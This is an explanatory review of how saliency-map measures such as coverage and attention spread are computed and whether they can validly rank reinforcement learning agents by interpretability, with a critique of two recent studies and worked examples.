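# Can saliency-map coverage and attention spread rank reinforcement learning agents by interpretability?

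## What does it mean to measure an agent's interpretability from saliency maps?

A saliency map is a heat map over an image that shows how much each region matters for one output of a neural network. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, use these maps to see which parts of the screen matter to a program that plays a video game. Some studies summarize the maps with two numbers. Coverage is the share of the image whose saliency exceeds a threshold, and attention spread is how widely the saliency is distributed over the image ("attention" here means the places where saliency is high). *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Pandev, 2025) lists both among the "interpretability metrics" for five game-playing programs. Ranking programs by interpretability from these numbers requires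 several assumptions, most of which have little to do with how the numbers are calculated.

### The agent and its network

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes the state of its environment, picks an action, receives a reward (often zero) and moves to a new state. It learns a policy, a rule that assigns actions to states, through training that aims for the largest total reward. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) distinguishes deterministic policies, which give one action for each state, from stochastic policies, which give every action a probability. Many agents also learn a value function, which estimates how much reward will follow if the agent keeps to its policy.

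When the state is an image, the agent processes it with a convolutional neural network. Each convolutional layer slides a set of small filters across its input, and each filter produces a grid of numbers, called a feature map, with high values where the filter's pattern occurs. The next layer applies its own filters to those feature maps. Most networks also shrink the feature maps along the way. If a network halves the width and height of a 64×64 image three times, the resulting feature maps have 8×8 cells, and each cell depends on a patch of the original image, called its receptive field. Further layers then turn the last feature maps into the network's outputs.

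An agent's outputs depend on its algorithm. An agent trained with PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) has a policy output, with one score per action, and a separate value output, which is a single number. A DQN (Deep Q-Network) has one Q-value per action, which is an estimate of the future reward if the agent takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. The agent normally takes the action with the highest Q-value, so the same numbers serve as action scores and as estimates of future reward. Each saliency map is computed for one chosen output, so the map for "jump" and the map for the value estimate can differ for the same agent on the same frame. Anyone who compares a PPO agent with a DQN agent therefore has to decide first which outputs correspond.

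Most saliency experiments on agents have used Atari 2600 games, as Saulières notes. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) argue in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* that agents playing Atari games keep meeting near-identical states, so a good score may reflect memorised sequences of moves. Their alternative, the Procgen Benchmark, has 16 games in which a program generates the levels at random, so researchers can train an agent on some levels and test it on others. All 16 games use 64×64 colour images and the same 15 actions.

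CoinRun, one of the 16, is a simple platform game in which the character starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right, past saws, pacing enemies and chasms. In the original version, from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the only reward comes from collecting the coin, and a level ends when the character collects it or dies, or after 1,000 time steps. An earlier release also painted the character's velocity onto the image. The Procgen version dropped this, which made the game harder and means that saliency maps from the two versions aren't strictly comparable, because part of the screen shows the character's speed in only one of them.

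### Where the maps come from

*Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents* (2019) describes saliency maps as values for how important single pixels or small patches are to the Q-function or the current decision. The main families of methods define "important" differently.

- Gradient methods compute how strongly the output would respond to a tiny change in each pixel.
- Grad-CAM works inside the network: it weights the feature maps of a chosen convolutional layer by their average gradients and sums them into one coarse heat map.
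- Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output score and hands it back layer by layer, under rules that keep the total constant, until the pixels share the whole score between them.
- Perturbation methods alter the image, for example by blurring a small spot, and record how far the output moves.
- Some networks contain a self-attention module, or a similar learned mask, that weights regions of the image as part of the computation, and researchers read those weights off as a map.

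Saulières counts 32 works that apply saliency maps to reinforcement learning agents. Of these, 15 use built-in mechanisms, 10 use perturbation, and 7 use gradient methods such as Grad-CAM.

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) point out in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that saliency maps have no ground truth to check them against, and that different methods may produce different maps of the same agent. They prefer relevance propagation because its maps tend to be sharper than gradient maps and take less computation than perturbation maps, but they repeat their key results with the other methods. The methods sometimes agree. *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (2019) applied the blurring method to an agent with a built-in mask and found that the two maps corresponded well, judging by the example frames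 it prints.

That paper also compared two agents by eye. The agent with the mask was sensitive to fairly narrow areas along the path it might take next, whereas an ordinary agent's policy depended more on the area immediately in front of the player and on the score display. Coverage and spread could quantify this kind of contrast, which would be useful because an agent produces a new map for every frame it plays, far too many to look through. The usual practice, in which a researcher inspects a few frames and explains the agent's strategy from them, is also prone to confirmation bias, as Beylier and colleagues complain. The case for measuring something is therefore pretty strong, but it's much less clear that the size of the highlighted area is the right thing to measure.

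### Three things that go by the name of interpretability

People often call an agent interpretable when a person can predict what it will do or notice when it does the right thing for the wrong reason. The direct way to measure this is to test whether people can do these things. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul et al., 2017) reports that seeing saliency maps improved non-experts' ability to reason about the agents. This is evidence that maps can help, but it doesn't show whether wide maps help more than narrow ones, which we would need to know to rank agents by coverage.

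Only 55 of the 238 papers on explainable reinforcement learning in Saulières's count ran a user study. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), cited in the same survey, divide evaluation methods into tests with experts on a real task, tests with lay people, and "functionally-grounded" tests, which use a formula in place of human judgement. Coverage and attention spread are functionally-grounded measures, so their value depends on how well one can argue that they reflect human judgement.

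Faithfulness, by contrast, is the degree to which a map shows what the network's output depends on. It is a property of the explanation, not the agent, so one method can produce a faithful map of an agent and another method an unfaithful one. Researchers have often assumed that maps are faithful. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 claims about agents from 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. All 46 treated the salient area as the agent's focus, 40 also explained the agent's behaviour, and only 3 came with further experimental evidence. Some of the claims would be hard to test. One was that an agent noticed a diver, misunderstood it as an enemy and shot at it, and it's unclear what experiment could show that a network had not "misunderstood" a diver.

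Finally, interpretability can refer to whether people can understand the network's internal features. In a CoinRun network, a researcher might find one feature map that responds to coins and another that responds to saws, or only mixtures that no one can name. The researcher can't tell these cases apart from a heat map over the input, because two networks may be sensitive to the same pixels and still represent them differently.

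An agent can easily have one of these properties without the others. The coin in CoinRun is always at the far right, so an agent could learn to run right and jump over whatever is in the way while ignoring the coin. Anyone could predict its moves after watching for a few minutes, but the obvious explanation, that it is going for the coin, would be false, and ordinary levels would not reveal the mistake. Its internal features might also be a jumble. This agent is interpretable in the sense of being predictable, and a study that reports one number for interpretability should specify which sense that number measures. In practice, researchers tend to treat the saliency map as a stand-in for interpretability. *Free-Lunch Saliency*, for example, remarks that interpretability "often comes in the form of saliency maps".

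### Reliability and construct validity

Suppose someone tries to find out which of two textbooks is clearer by measuring what share of each a student has highlighted.

A measurement is reliable if it gives consistent results when someone repeats it or when incidental choices change. If we measure a book's clarity by counting the lines a student marked, two people will get the same count, and so will someone who recounts next week. But the count may change if another student marks the book, or if the same student uses a thicker pen. Construct validity is whether the count measures the property it is named after, here clarity. A student may mark many lines because every line is worth remembering or because they couldn't tell what mattered, and counting more carefully won't show which.

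Construct validity comes from psychology, where researchers have to measure traits, such as personality, that nobody can observe directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) takes its definition from Cronbach and Meehl (1955) and argues that AI evaluation needs the same discipline. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) describes reliability as necessary but insufficient, since a benchmark can give the same score each time while systematically missing part of what it is meant to measure. Both works are about tests for language models, but their reasoning applies to saliency maps with little adjustment.

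*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which is also about language models, follows Jacobs and Wallach in listing components of construct validity, and these set fairly concrete requirements for a measure like coverage. Content validity means that the measure captures all the relevant aspects of the property. Coverage already has a problem here because it ignores what is highlighted, so a patch over a saw gets the same score as an equally large patch over empty sky. Convergent validity means agreement with other measures of the same property, so agents that do well on coverage should also be the ones whose next action people predict correctly most often. Predictive validity would require coverage to predict something useful, such as how quickly an engineer finds a fault in the agent. Coverage would lack discriminant validity if it turned out to measure the agent's skill or the clutter of the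 scene instead of interpretability.

On this account, validity is a matter of degree and depends on context. Coverage might be adequate for comparing CoinRun agents but useless for driving systems.

### What a ranking needs

For a ranking of agents by coverage or attention spread to mean what it appears to mean, four things have to hold.

1. The number is stable under incidental choices, such as the layer or the threshold.
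2. The difference comes from the agents, and not from the frames they happened to see or the luck of one training run.
3. The map is faithful to the network.
4. The number tracks interpretability, in a stated sense and in a known direction.

A ranking is stable if the agents stay in the same order, even if their values change. For example, raising the threshold could halve every agent's coverage without changing the ranking. If it makes two agents swap places, the ranking depends partly on the threshold.

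The requirement that the difference come from the agents is harder to meet in reinforcement learning than in image classification, because agents generate their own images. For example, if a CoinRun agent dies at the first saw, all its maps come from the start of a level. Beylier and colleagues compute their maps on a fixed set of inputs throughout training, so that they can attribute a change in the result to the network's weights. Chance also affects training. The same algorithm run with a different seed (the random starting point of a training run) produces a different agent, so a difference between one PPO agent and one DQN agent does not establish a difference between the two algorithms.

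On faithfulness, Beylier and colleagues state that attention profiles alone cannot establish whether the policy uses the features in question, so they add behavioural tests. Their procedure, which combines fixed inputs, controlled comparisons, behavioural tests and several saliency methods, meets much of the first three requirements. It doesn't attempt the fourth because it is meant to trace what agents rely on, not to measure how easily people understand them.

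The fourth requirement also includes the direction of the measure, meaning whether higher or lower coverage is better. Low coverage could be good, because a person has only a few things to keep in mind, or bad, because the agent may be ignoring a hazard. Both readings are equally consistent with the definition of coverage.

Faithfulness may not be strictly necessary, because an unfaithful map might still yield a number that correlates with how well people understand agents, much as shoe size correlates with reading ability among schoolchildren. If someone demonstrated such a correlation over many agents, the number would have some use. But the correlation would be trustworthy only for the kinds of agents and games in which someone had checked it, and no one could explain why it held. The fourth requirement would also still apply, since finding the correlation requires measuring people's understanding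 directly. That takes far more work than checking stability, which involves little more than recomputing the same maps with other settings. It therefore makes sense to check stability first, because if the order of the agents changes with the threshold, there is no stable ranking to validate.

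## Which studies compare agents by these numbers, and what do they report?

Only two studies from 2025 and 2026 seem to compare reinforcement learning agents by how much of the image their saliency maps highlight. Pandev compares five agents in CoinRun and treats higher coverage as better. *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues, 2026) compares two network designs in a space shooter and treats lower coverage as better. The studies don't directly contradict each other, because they use different games and saliency methods, but taken at face value they leave it unclear whether high or low coverage is preferable.

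### Five agents in CoinRun

In a single-author preprint from May 2025, Pandev asks how curiosity changes what an agent attends to. Two of the five agents, DQN and PPO, learn only from the game's own reward, so one that never stumbles on the coin has nothing to learn from. The other three agents also receive a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states:

- ICM (Intrinsic Curiosity Module) learns to predict the features of the next frame from the current frame and the chosen action. The bonus is (β/2)‖φ̂(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ₊₁)‖², where φ(sₜ₊₁) stands for the actual features, φ̂(sₜ₊₁) for the predicted ones, and β is 0.015. A bad prediction therefore earns a large bonus.
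- RND (Random Network Distillation) trains one network to imitate a second network with fixed random weights. The imitation is poor on frames the agent has rarely seen, and the bonus is the squared error.
- Transformer-RND is a PPO agent with the RND bonus, and its network passes the convolutional features through four layers of self-attention before it computes the outputs.

Each agent trained on 10 levels for 1 million steps. That is a small experiment for this benchmark. The standard "easy" setting, which Trumpp and colleagues follow, has 200 training levels and 25 million steps. Pandev made Grad-CAM and relevance-propagation maps at five points in training, from step 0 to step 995,000, and summarized the agents in one table:

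| Agent | Coverage (%) | Silhouette score | Davies-Bouldin score | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICM | 37.6 | 0.46 | 0.83 | 4.91 |
| Transformer-RND | 35.2 | 0.42 | 0.91 | 4.67 |
| RND | 33.0 | 0.39 | 1.02 | 4.38 |
| PPO | 31.5 | 0.34 | 1.18 | 4.01 |
| DQN | 28.1 | 0.28 | 1.46 | 3.73 |

The three agents with a curiosity bonus have the highest coverage, and Pandev concludes that curiosity encourages agents to attend to a wider set of features. The coverage ranking doesn't closely follow skill. PPO and Transformer-RND earned the highest and most stable game rewards, yet PPO ranks fourth. DQN, whose reward stayed low and flat, ranks last.

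RND and PPO differ by only 1.5 percentage points, which on a 64×64 frame is about 61 pixels, slightly less than an 8×8 patch. The whole range from DQN to ICM is 9.5 points, or roughly a 20×20 patch. Pandev doesn't report how much coverage varies between frames or between training runs, so we can't tell whether these differences are large.

All four columns put the agents in the same order, but the last three probably don't describe the agents' networks at all, so the agreement is weak evidence of convergent validity. The silhouette and Davies-Bouldin scores measure how cleanly a set of points falls into clusters (higher silhouette and lower Davies-Bouldin scores are better). Pandev got the points by training a separate network, a variational autoencoder, on the frames each agent had collected. The autoencoder compresses each frame into 32 numbers and then tries to rebuild the frame from them.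 It has no access to the agent's weights. An agent that moves through the levels differently will collect different frames and so get different clusters, whatever its own network has learned.

Pandev takes the blurry reconstructions of DQN's frames as a sign that DQN represents its surroundings badly, but the frames could just as well have been hard to compress, or too similar to train a good autoencoder. So the columns may agree because agents with wide maps also visited varied places. Their agreement isn't evidence that wide maps make an agent interpretable.

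### What the table leaves open

Nobody could recompute the coverage column from the preprint. Pandev gives no formula for coverage and doesn't state which layer the Grad-CAM maps come from, what threshold separates highlighted from unhighlighted pixels, how many frames went into each average, or which of the five training checkpoints the table describes. The table has no error bars. It's also unclear which output the maps explain, which matters in a comparison of DQN with PPO.

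It is also a bit unclear which learning algorithm two of the agents use. ICM and RND are ways of computing a bonus, so each has to be paired with a learning algorithm. Pandev describes the agents as DQN plus "PPO variants", which suggests that both use PPO. But a later passage on agents that learn only from fresh experience, as PPO does, lists just PPO and Transformer-RND.

The table has no column for attention spread, although Pandev introduces the table as a report of "Grad-CAM coverage, attention spread, trajectory entropy, and clustering scores". The entropy column most likely shows how varied the agents' paths through the game were, because the introduction lists "trajectory entropy" separately from attention spread and the methods section derives it from the autoencoder. Entropy is also a common measure of how widely saliency is distributed, so readers could mistake the column for attention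 spread. The abstract lists two further measures as contributions of the work, "attention diversity" (the breadth of focus) and "attention change rate" (how quickly the focus shifts over time), but the paper gives no formula or values for either.

Even the coverage column, headed only "Coverage (%)", can be read in two ways. The natural interpretation is Grad-CAM coverage, since the sentence before the table points to it. But the discussion ranks Transformer-RND above every other agent on "exploration coverage", presumably the share of the level or of the possible states that an agent visited, while ICM ranks first in the table's coverage column. Either exploration coverage is a separate quantity whose values Pandev didn't print, or the text and the table contradict each other about which agent ranked first.

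The verbal descriptions are harder to reconcile. The introduction says DQN has "narrower and more static saliency" than the curious agents, which fits its coverage of 28.1%, the lowest of any agent. But the results section uses DQN as the example of diffuse attention, with "inconsistent, broad, and often misplaced activations", and the conclusion again calls its attention diffuse. ICM has the highest coverage, yet the results section says it "gradually focuses" on platform edges and collectibles, which means its maps become more precise.

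These results could be consistent, because coverage measures area and spread can measure distance. A map with a few small spots in opposite corners has low coverage and high spread, and DQN's maps might look like that. Transformer-RND, which according to the discussion combines wide coverage with the lowest attention spread of the five, might have one large compact patch. On this reading, the ideal agent's map highlights a large but compact area of the screen.

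Neither reading of attention spread fits the rest of the text. Pandev writes that ICM "outperforms in all categories", and the previous sentence lists attention spread as one of those categories. If low spread is good, then Transformer-RND beats ICM on it and ICM doesn't win every category. If high spread is good, then Transformer-RND is the worst of the five, and its low spread shouldn't be listed among its strengths. The table's caption gives the better direction for entropy and the two clustering scores but not for coverage. The only evidence that higher coverage is better is the claim that ICM wins every category and the discussion's praise for "broader spatial attention".

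Pandev acknowledges some of these limitations, including that the preprint covers one environment with fixed settings. In a short section on metrics that disagree with intuition, Pandev notes that DQN scores high on a third clustering measure, suspects that its representations are compact but poor, and sensibly recommends checking such numbers against visualizations and behaviour. The finding that curious agents have wider Grad-CAM maps could well be true, but for now it is a hypothesis supported by one set of numbers. It would be worth testing with a stated threshold and several training runs per agent.

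### Two encoders in Starpilot

Trumpp and colleagues set out to test whether agents play better when they see sharper images. Researchers usually shrink game frames to 64×64 or 84×84 pixels, a habit from when hardware was slower. The team built Procgen-HD, a version of the Procgen games that renders at other resolutions. The levels, rules and field of view stay the same, so a 112×112 frame shows the same scene as a 64×64 frame in finer detail.

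They then trained PPO agents with two encoders (the part of the network that turns the image into features). The first, Impala, is the usual choice for these games. It flattens its final feature maps into one list of numbers and feeds them to a fully connected layer, whose size grows with the square of the resolution. In one 96×96 configuration, this layer holds 80% of the network's 4.4 million parameters. The second encoder, Impoola, has the same convolutional layers but averages each final feature map down to one number, so its size doesn't depend on the resolution. The equivalent Impoola network has about 0.9 million parameters.

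Higher resolution helped Impoola but mostly not Impala. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is optimal, Impoola reached 0.674 across all 16 games at 112×112, while Impala peaked at 0.527 at 80×80. The saliency analysis is meant to help explain this difference, as is a count of dormant neurons, units that stay nearly inactive. In the easy setting, the share of dormant neurons in Impala grew with the resolution, which suggests that the larger network wasn't using its extra capacity.

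For the saliency maps, Trumpp and colleagues chose Starpilot, a game in which the agent has to track small, fast projectiles and enemies. The procedure has few steps and they state each one:

1. Compute how strongly the output responds to each input pixel, once for the log-probability of the action (the policy output) and once for the value output, and take the absolute size of the gradient.
2. Rescale the result to between 0 and 1, with clipping at the 99th percentile so that a handful of extreme pixels doesn't set the scale for the whole frame.
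3. Mark every pixel above 0.1 as attended.
4. Report mask sparsity, the share of pixels below the threshold, as an average over all frames from five full episodes.

Impoola's policy sparsity rose steadily from about 0.72 at 64×64 to about 0.82 at 112×112, so its coverage, which is one minus sparsity, fell from about 28% to about 18%. In the example masks, the remaining area is concentrated on the agent's own ship, nearby enemies and projectiles, and the background is mostly gone. Impala's policy sparsity stayed roughly flat on the test levels, and its masks remained diffuse at every resolution. The value maps were broad for both encoders and hardly changed. Trumpp and colleagues expected this because the value output is an assessment of the whole situation, so its gradient should spread over the whole scene.

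Impala's flat result is fairly good evidence that pixel size alone doesn't explain the drop in coverage at higher resolution. Pixel size could matter if, for instance, the gradient follows the outlines of objects. Smaller pixels would make the outlines thinner, so they would take up a smaller share of the frame even if the agent relied on the same things. (The number of highlighted pixels rises from about 1,150 to about 2,260, because a 112×112 frame has three times as many pixels.) But Impala trained on the same game at the same resolutions and went through the same procedure, so an effect of pixel size alone should have appeared there too. This evidence isn't conclusive, since two networks with different final layers could produce gradients with different textures, but Pandev's comparison lacks this kind of control.

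The analysis covers only one game out of 16, at one network width, and Trumpp and colleagues picked that game because higher resolution helped a great deal there. A useful check would be to repeat the analysis in CoinRun, where higher resolution hardly changes the score because the obstacles are already large enough to make out at 64×64. If Impoola's coverage fell just as much there, the more focused maps wouldn't explain the better play in Starpilot. Trumpp and colleagues word their claim carefully, writing that the saliency analysis "suggests" a mechanism, and they don't rank the agents by interpretability or claim that Impoola is easier to understand. They use coverage as one clue about why one network outscores another and never propose it as a measure of interpretability, so they had no need to validate it as one.

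Still, the two studies show that a coverage figure means little without its context. DQN's coverage of 28.1% is the worst value in Pandev's table. Impoola's coverage at 64×64 is also 28%, but there it is a high starting point, and the agent improves as coverage falls. The match is a coincidence, because a Grad-CAM map and a thresholded gradient map have quite different textures and Pandev's threshold is unknown. No one can look up whether 28% is a lot. Neither study tested with people whether wide or narrow attention makes an agent easier to follow.

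### How common is the practice?

Few studies compare agents by highlighted area, and few measure saliency maps in reinforcement learning systematically at all. As of November 2025, Beylier and colleagues knew of only two earlier studies that had analysed such maps quantitatively and systematically. Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) tracked how much relevance a DQN agent assigned to objects in the game Breakout as it trained, and Guo and colleagues (2021) measured how closely the maps of PPO agents matched human gaze. Both measures depend on where the saliency is. A search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no other study that compares reinforcement learning agents by area alone or by the entropy of their maps, although it could have missed work published elsewhere.

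The closest study, *Revealing Human Attention Patterns from Gameplay Analysis for Reinforcement Learning* (Krauss and Yairi, 2025), compares trained agents with amateur human players on six Atari games. For each game and each kind of player, Krauss and Yairi used recordings of play to train a network to predict the player's next action from a masked version of the frame, so the mask had to keep whatever was useful for the prediction. The masks for human play were sparser than those for the agents and agreed better with a model of human gaze.

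Two features of this design limit what we can learn from it about coverage. The masks come from a network trained on the recordings, so they show which parts of the screen help to predict a player, which may differ from what the player used. The experimenter also sets a ceiling on the mask's average value. A ceiling of 0.05, for instance, pushes the network to keep no more than 5% of the features on average. The agents outperform humans on average at these games, so the narrower maps in this comparison belonged to the weaker player, the opposite of the Starpilot result.

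Comparisons of width by eye are easier to find, and they tend to favour narrow maps. *CMRL* (2026) presents a drone-navigation agent whose Grad-CAM maps concentrate on large obstacles and their outlines, while a rival agent's maps also spread over the background. It links this difference to the new agent's better flying. *Pay Attention to What and Where?* (2025) goes further and claims "superior interpretability" over another Atari agent because its own agent's attention masks are sharper and fit the objects more exactly. Like Pandev, it ranks agents by interpretability from attention maps, but it has the opposite preference and gives no number. The claim also combines sharpness with accuracy, so a sharp mask in the wrong place would presumably not have counted.

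Most recent studies that quantify agents' maps take location into account. *CAMAL* (Hundal, Dong and colleagues, 2026) evaluates PPO agents in four tasks based on the game Doom and measures alignment as the overlap between a Grad-CAM map and a mask of the relevant image regions. *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) scores four agents by how well the attended pixels match the task-relevant ones. *Reward-Conditioned Attention* (2026) measures how much of a transformer-based agent's attention goes to other road users in simulated driving.

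Researchers who study robot policies also describe maps as broad or sparse, but more cautiously. *VLA-Trace* (2026) finds that one robot-control model spreads its attention broadly while another concentrates it on a few patches. It also reports how much the attention overlaps with the robot and the objects it handles, and connects the difference between the models to how much each relies on the written instruction. *Multi-View Unified Camera Fields* (2026) rules out comparing its maps numerically between policies, because each map is rescaled separately, so equally bright regions in two maps may not carry the same weight. Grad-CAM maps rescaled this way have the same problem.

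Outside reinforcement learning, *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (2026) measures attention spread by dividing each image into a 14×14 grid and computing the normalized entropy of a model's attention over the 196 cells. A score of 1 means perfectly even attention, and 0 means that all of it falls on one cell. Models with one type of text decoder scored about 0.999, and models with another type scored between roughly 0.86 and 0.95. The nearly even maps best matched where people looked, presumably because their slight peaks were in the right places, while the more concentrated maps came closer to how sharply people focus. Ranking these models by similarity to human attention would therefore give opposite orders depending on whether similarity was measured by location or by concentration.

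## How are coverage and attention spread computed, and what do they quantify?

Coverage and attention spread are computed from a finished saliency map, so both depend on every choice made in producing it. Pandev's coverage figures most likely come from Grad-CAM. Omae and Takahashi (2025), in *Grad-CAM for Visualizing Attention Regions of PCA and SVM Layers*, counted about 31,000 citations of the original Grad-CAM paper, more than for any of the twelve related methods they list.

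### From a network's output to a heat map

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, developed the method for image classifiers, networks that assign a class such as "tiger cat" to a photograph. It has six steps:

1. Choose an output y and a convolutional layer. The layer has feature maps F₁, F₂ and so on, each a grid of Z cells, and Fₖ(i, j) is the activation in row i and column j of map k.
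2. Compute the gradient ∂y/∂Fₖ(i, j) for every cell, which is the rate at which y would change if that one activation rose slightly. Then average the gradients over each feature map to get one weight per map: wₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Fₖ(i, j).
3. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add them up: S(i, j) = Σₖ wₖ Fₖ(i, j).
4. Set negative values to zero: L(i, j) = max(0, S(i, j)).
5. Enlarge L to the size of the image by bilinear interpolation, which blends the values of neighbouring cells.
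6. Normalise, usually by dividing by the largest value: M(i, j) = L(i, j) / max L.

Suppose the chosen layer in a CoinRun agent had only two feature maps, one that responds to saws and one that responds to coins, and y is the score for jumping. The saw map has a weight of 0.5 and the coin map has a weight of −0.2. A cell where the saw map is 3 and the coin map is 0 gets a value of 1.5. A cell where the saw map is 0 and the coin map is 2 gets −0.4, which step 4 turns into 0. In the finished map, the saw is bright and the coin is invisible, even though the coin lowers the score for jumping.

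A Grad-CAM map therefore shows only the regions that raise the score of the chosen output. Selvaraju and colleagues had good reason to drop the regions that lower it, because in photographs these tend to belong to other objects. When they kept the negative values in a test that involves drawing a box around the named object, the error rate rose from about 60% to 75%. This reasoning applies less well to games, where an action isn't an object in the picture. A saw may lower the score for running and raise the score for jumping, so it could be missing from the running map but dominate the jumping map. Selvaraju and colleagues also describe a variant that flips the sign of the gradients to highlight whatever lowers the score. Trumpp and colleagues take the absolute value of each pixel's gradient, so they count influence in both directions. This is one more reason not to compare their coverage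 figures with Pandev's.

The averaging in step 2 is easiest to justify for a network that itself averages each feature map down to one number and adds these numbers up with fixed weights vₖ. Its output is

y = Σₖ vₖ · (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ Fₖ(i, j) = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ Σₖ vₖ Fₖ(i, j).

The right-hand side splits the score exactly into one contribution per cell. Every cell of map k has the same gradient, vₖ/Z, so averaging the gradients loses no information, and step 3 recovers these contributions up to a constant factor. If a network flattens its feature maps instead, as the Impala encoder does, the gradient can differ between cells, and using one average per map may put saliency in the wrong place.

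Several of the related methods that Omae and Takahashi list differ from Grad-CAM mainly in how they weight the feature maps. HiRes-CAM multiplies each cell by its own gradient instead of averaging the gradients across each map, as Grad-CAM does. Score-CAM masks the input image with each feature map in turn and uses the resulting score, rather than gradients, as that map's weight. Eigen-CAM extracts the main pattern the feature maps share without considering any output, so coverage computed from it would describe where the features are active, regardless of how the agent uses them.

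### What replaces the image class in an agent

Selvaraju and colleagues point out that y can be any output that has a gradient, so applying Grad-CAM to an agent requires only a choice of y, not a new formula. *Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games* (Weitkamp, van der Pol and Akata, 2019) uses an action's score before the softmax, the function that turns the scores into probabilities. *Visual Diagnostics for Deep Reinforcement Learning Policy Development* (Luo, Green and colleagues, 2018), which studies a simulated drone that collects cubes, uses the action's probability.

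These choices can produce different maps. If hₐ is the score of action a and πₐ is its probability, the chain rule gives

∂πₐ/∂F = πₐ (∂hₐ/∂F − Σ_b π_b ∂h_b/∂F),

where the sum runs over all actions b. The bracket compares the effect on action a's score with the average effect on all the scores. If the sight of a coin raised the scores of all 15 CoinRun actions equally, a map of the raw score could highlight the coin, but the coin would add nothing to a map of the probability, because it makes no difference to what the agent does. The probability therefore seems the better choice for explaining a decision. One drawback is that the bracket shrinks towards zero when the agent is almost certain of its action, and normalisation then magnifies very small effects. (Trumpp and colleagues use the logarithm of the probability. Its gradient lacks the factor πₐ in front of the bracket, but that factor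 is the same for every cell, so in Grad-CAM both versions give the same normalised map.)

The researcher also has to decide which action to explain. Luo and colleagues' drone samples its actions according to their probabilities, so it sometimes takes an unlikely action. One of their maps explains a low-probability move to the left. A map for the most probable action on the same frame might look quite different.

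Hundal and colleagues avoid this decision by using a PPO agent's value output. They reason that a game state has no known correct action, unlike a photograph with its correct label, but the value output is a single number for every state. If a saw lowers the expected reward, its contribution to the value map is negative and step 4 removes it, so the map tends to show what raises the expected reward and omit what lowers it. For a DQN agent, the natural choice is the Q-value of an action.

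### Coverage

Coverage at threshold t is the share of cells in the normalised map that exceed t. With N cells in total,

C(t) = (number of cells with M(i, j) > t) / N.

The cells can be those of the original coarse grid or the pixels of the enlarged map. On an 8×8 grid, each cell is 1.6% of the image, so coverage on a single frame can only change in steps of 1.6 percentage points.

Researchers have no standard threshold. Trumpp and colleagues set it at 0.1 for their gradient maps, and Selvaraju and colleagues used 15% of the maximum to turn heat maps into boxes. Coverage can distinguish agents only if the threshold is a saliency value. *Deriving Decision-Relevant Visual Features from Human Gameplay for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead keeps a chosen top fraction of the features in a map based on human gaze. This produces masks of equal size, which are easy to compare, but it also fixes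 the coverage in advance, so every agent would get the same figure.

### Attention spread

Attention spread has at least two reasonable definitions. Both begin by rescaling the map so that its values sum to 1, which gives each cell its share of the total saliency:

p(i, j) = M(i, j) / Σ M.

One definition is the entropy of these shares, H = −Σ p ln p, where cells with a share of zero contribute nothing. Entropy is 0 if all the saliency falls on one cell and reaches its maximum, ln N, if all N cells have equal shares. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) applies the same formula to the self-attention weights of language models, which already sum to 1, and by default normalises the result by dividing it by ln N.

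The exponential of entropy, e^H, is easier to picture than entropy itself because it is an effective number of cells. A map with an effective number of 10 is as spread out, by this measure, as a map with 10 equally bright cells and the rest dark.

The other definition uses distance. The centre of mass is the average position of the cells, weighted by their shares. If d(i, j) is the distance of a cell from that point, the root-mean-square distance is

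D = √(Σ p(i, j) · d(i, j)²).

Entropy depends on how evenly saliency is distributed across the cells, while D depends on how far apart the salient cells are. If a study reports "attention spread" without a formula, the term could refer to either measure, and the two can rank the same pair of maps in opposite orders.

### A worked example

Take two normalised maps on a 4×4 grid:

| | Map A | Map B |
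|---|---|---|
| Cell values | one at 1.0, three at 0.6, twelve at 0.1 | two at 1.0, six at 0.3, eight at 0 |
| Coverage at t = 0.5 | 25% | 12.5% |
| Entropy | 2.31 nats | 1.91 nats |
| Effective number of cells | 10.0 | 6.7 |

Four of the 16 cells in map A exceed 0.5, so its coverage is 25%. To compute the entropy, we first divide each cell's value by the total, 4.0. This gives a share p of 0.25 for the brightest cell, 0.15 for each of the next three and 0.025 for each of the 12 faint cells. The terms −p ln p are then 0.347, 0.285 and 0.092, so the entropy is 0.347 + 3 × 0.285 + 12 × 0.092 = 2.31 nats. The unit is the nat because the formula uses the natural logarithm. Base-2 logarithms would give 3.33 bits.

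Both measures rank map A as wider, but for partly different reasons. Coverage includes only the four cells that pass the threshold, while entropy also includes the twelve faint cells. Those twelve hold 30% of the saliency and contribute nearly half of the entropy, which raises the effective number of cells to 10.

Entropy is therefore sensitive to how normalisation changes the faint cells. The Grad-CAM code in aitlas, a Python library, subtracts the map's smallest value before dividing by the largest, a common step that barely changes how the maps look. In map A, this turns the values 1.0, 0.6 and 0.1 into 1.0, 0.56 and 0. Coverage at 0.5 stays at 25%, but the effective number of cells falls from 10.0 to 3.9. Map B already has a minimum of 0, so its effective number stays at 6.7 and it now ranks as the wider of the two.

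Subtracting the minimum can also distort coverage if the map still contains negative values. Weitkamp and colleagues replace step 4 with the ELU function, which leaves positive values alone and squeezes negative ones to between −1 and 0. Subtracting the minimum from such a map gives positive saliency to cells that had no influence on the output, and some of them may pass a low threshold.

### Units, resolution and averages

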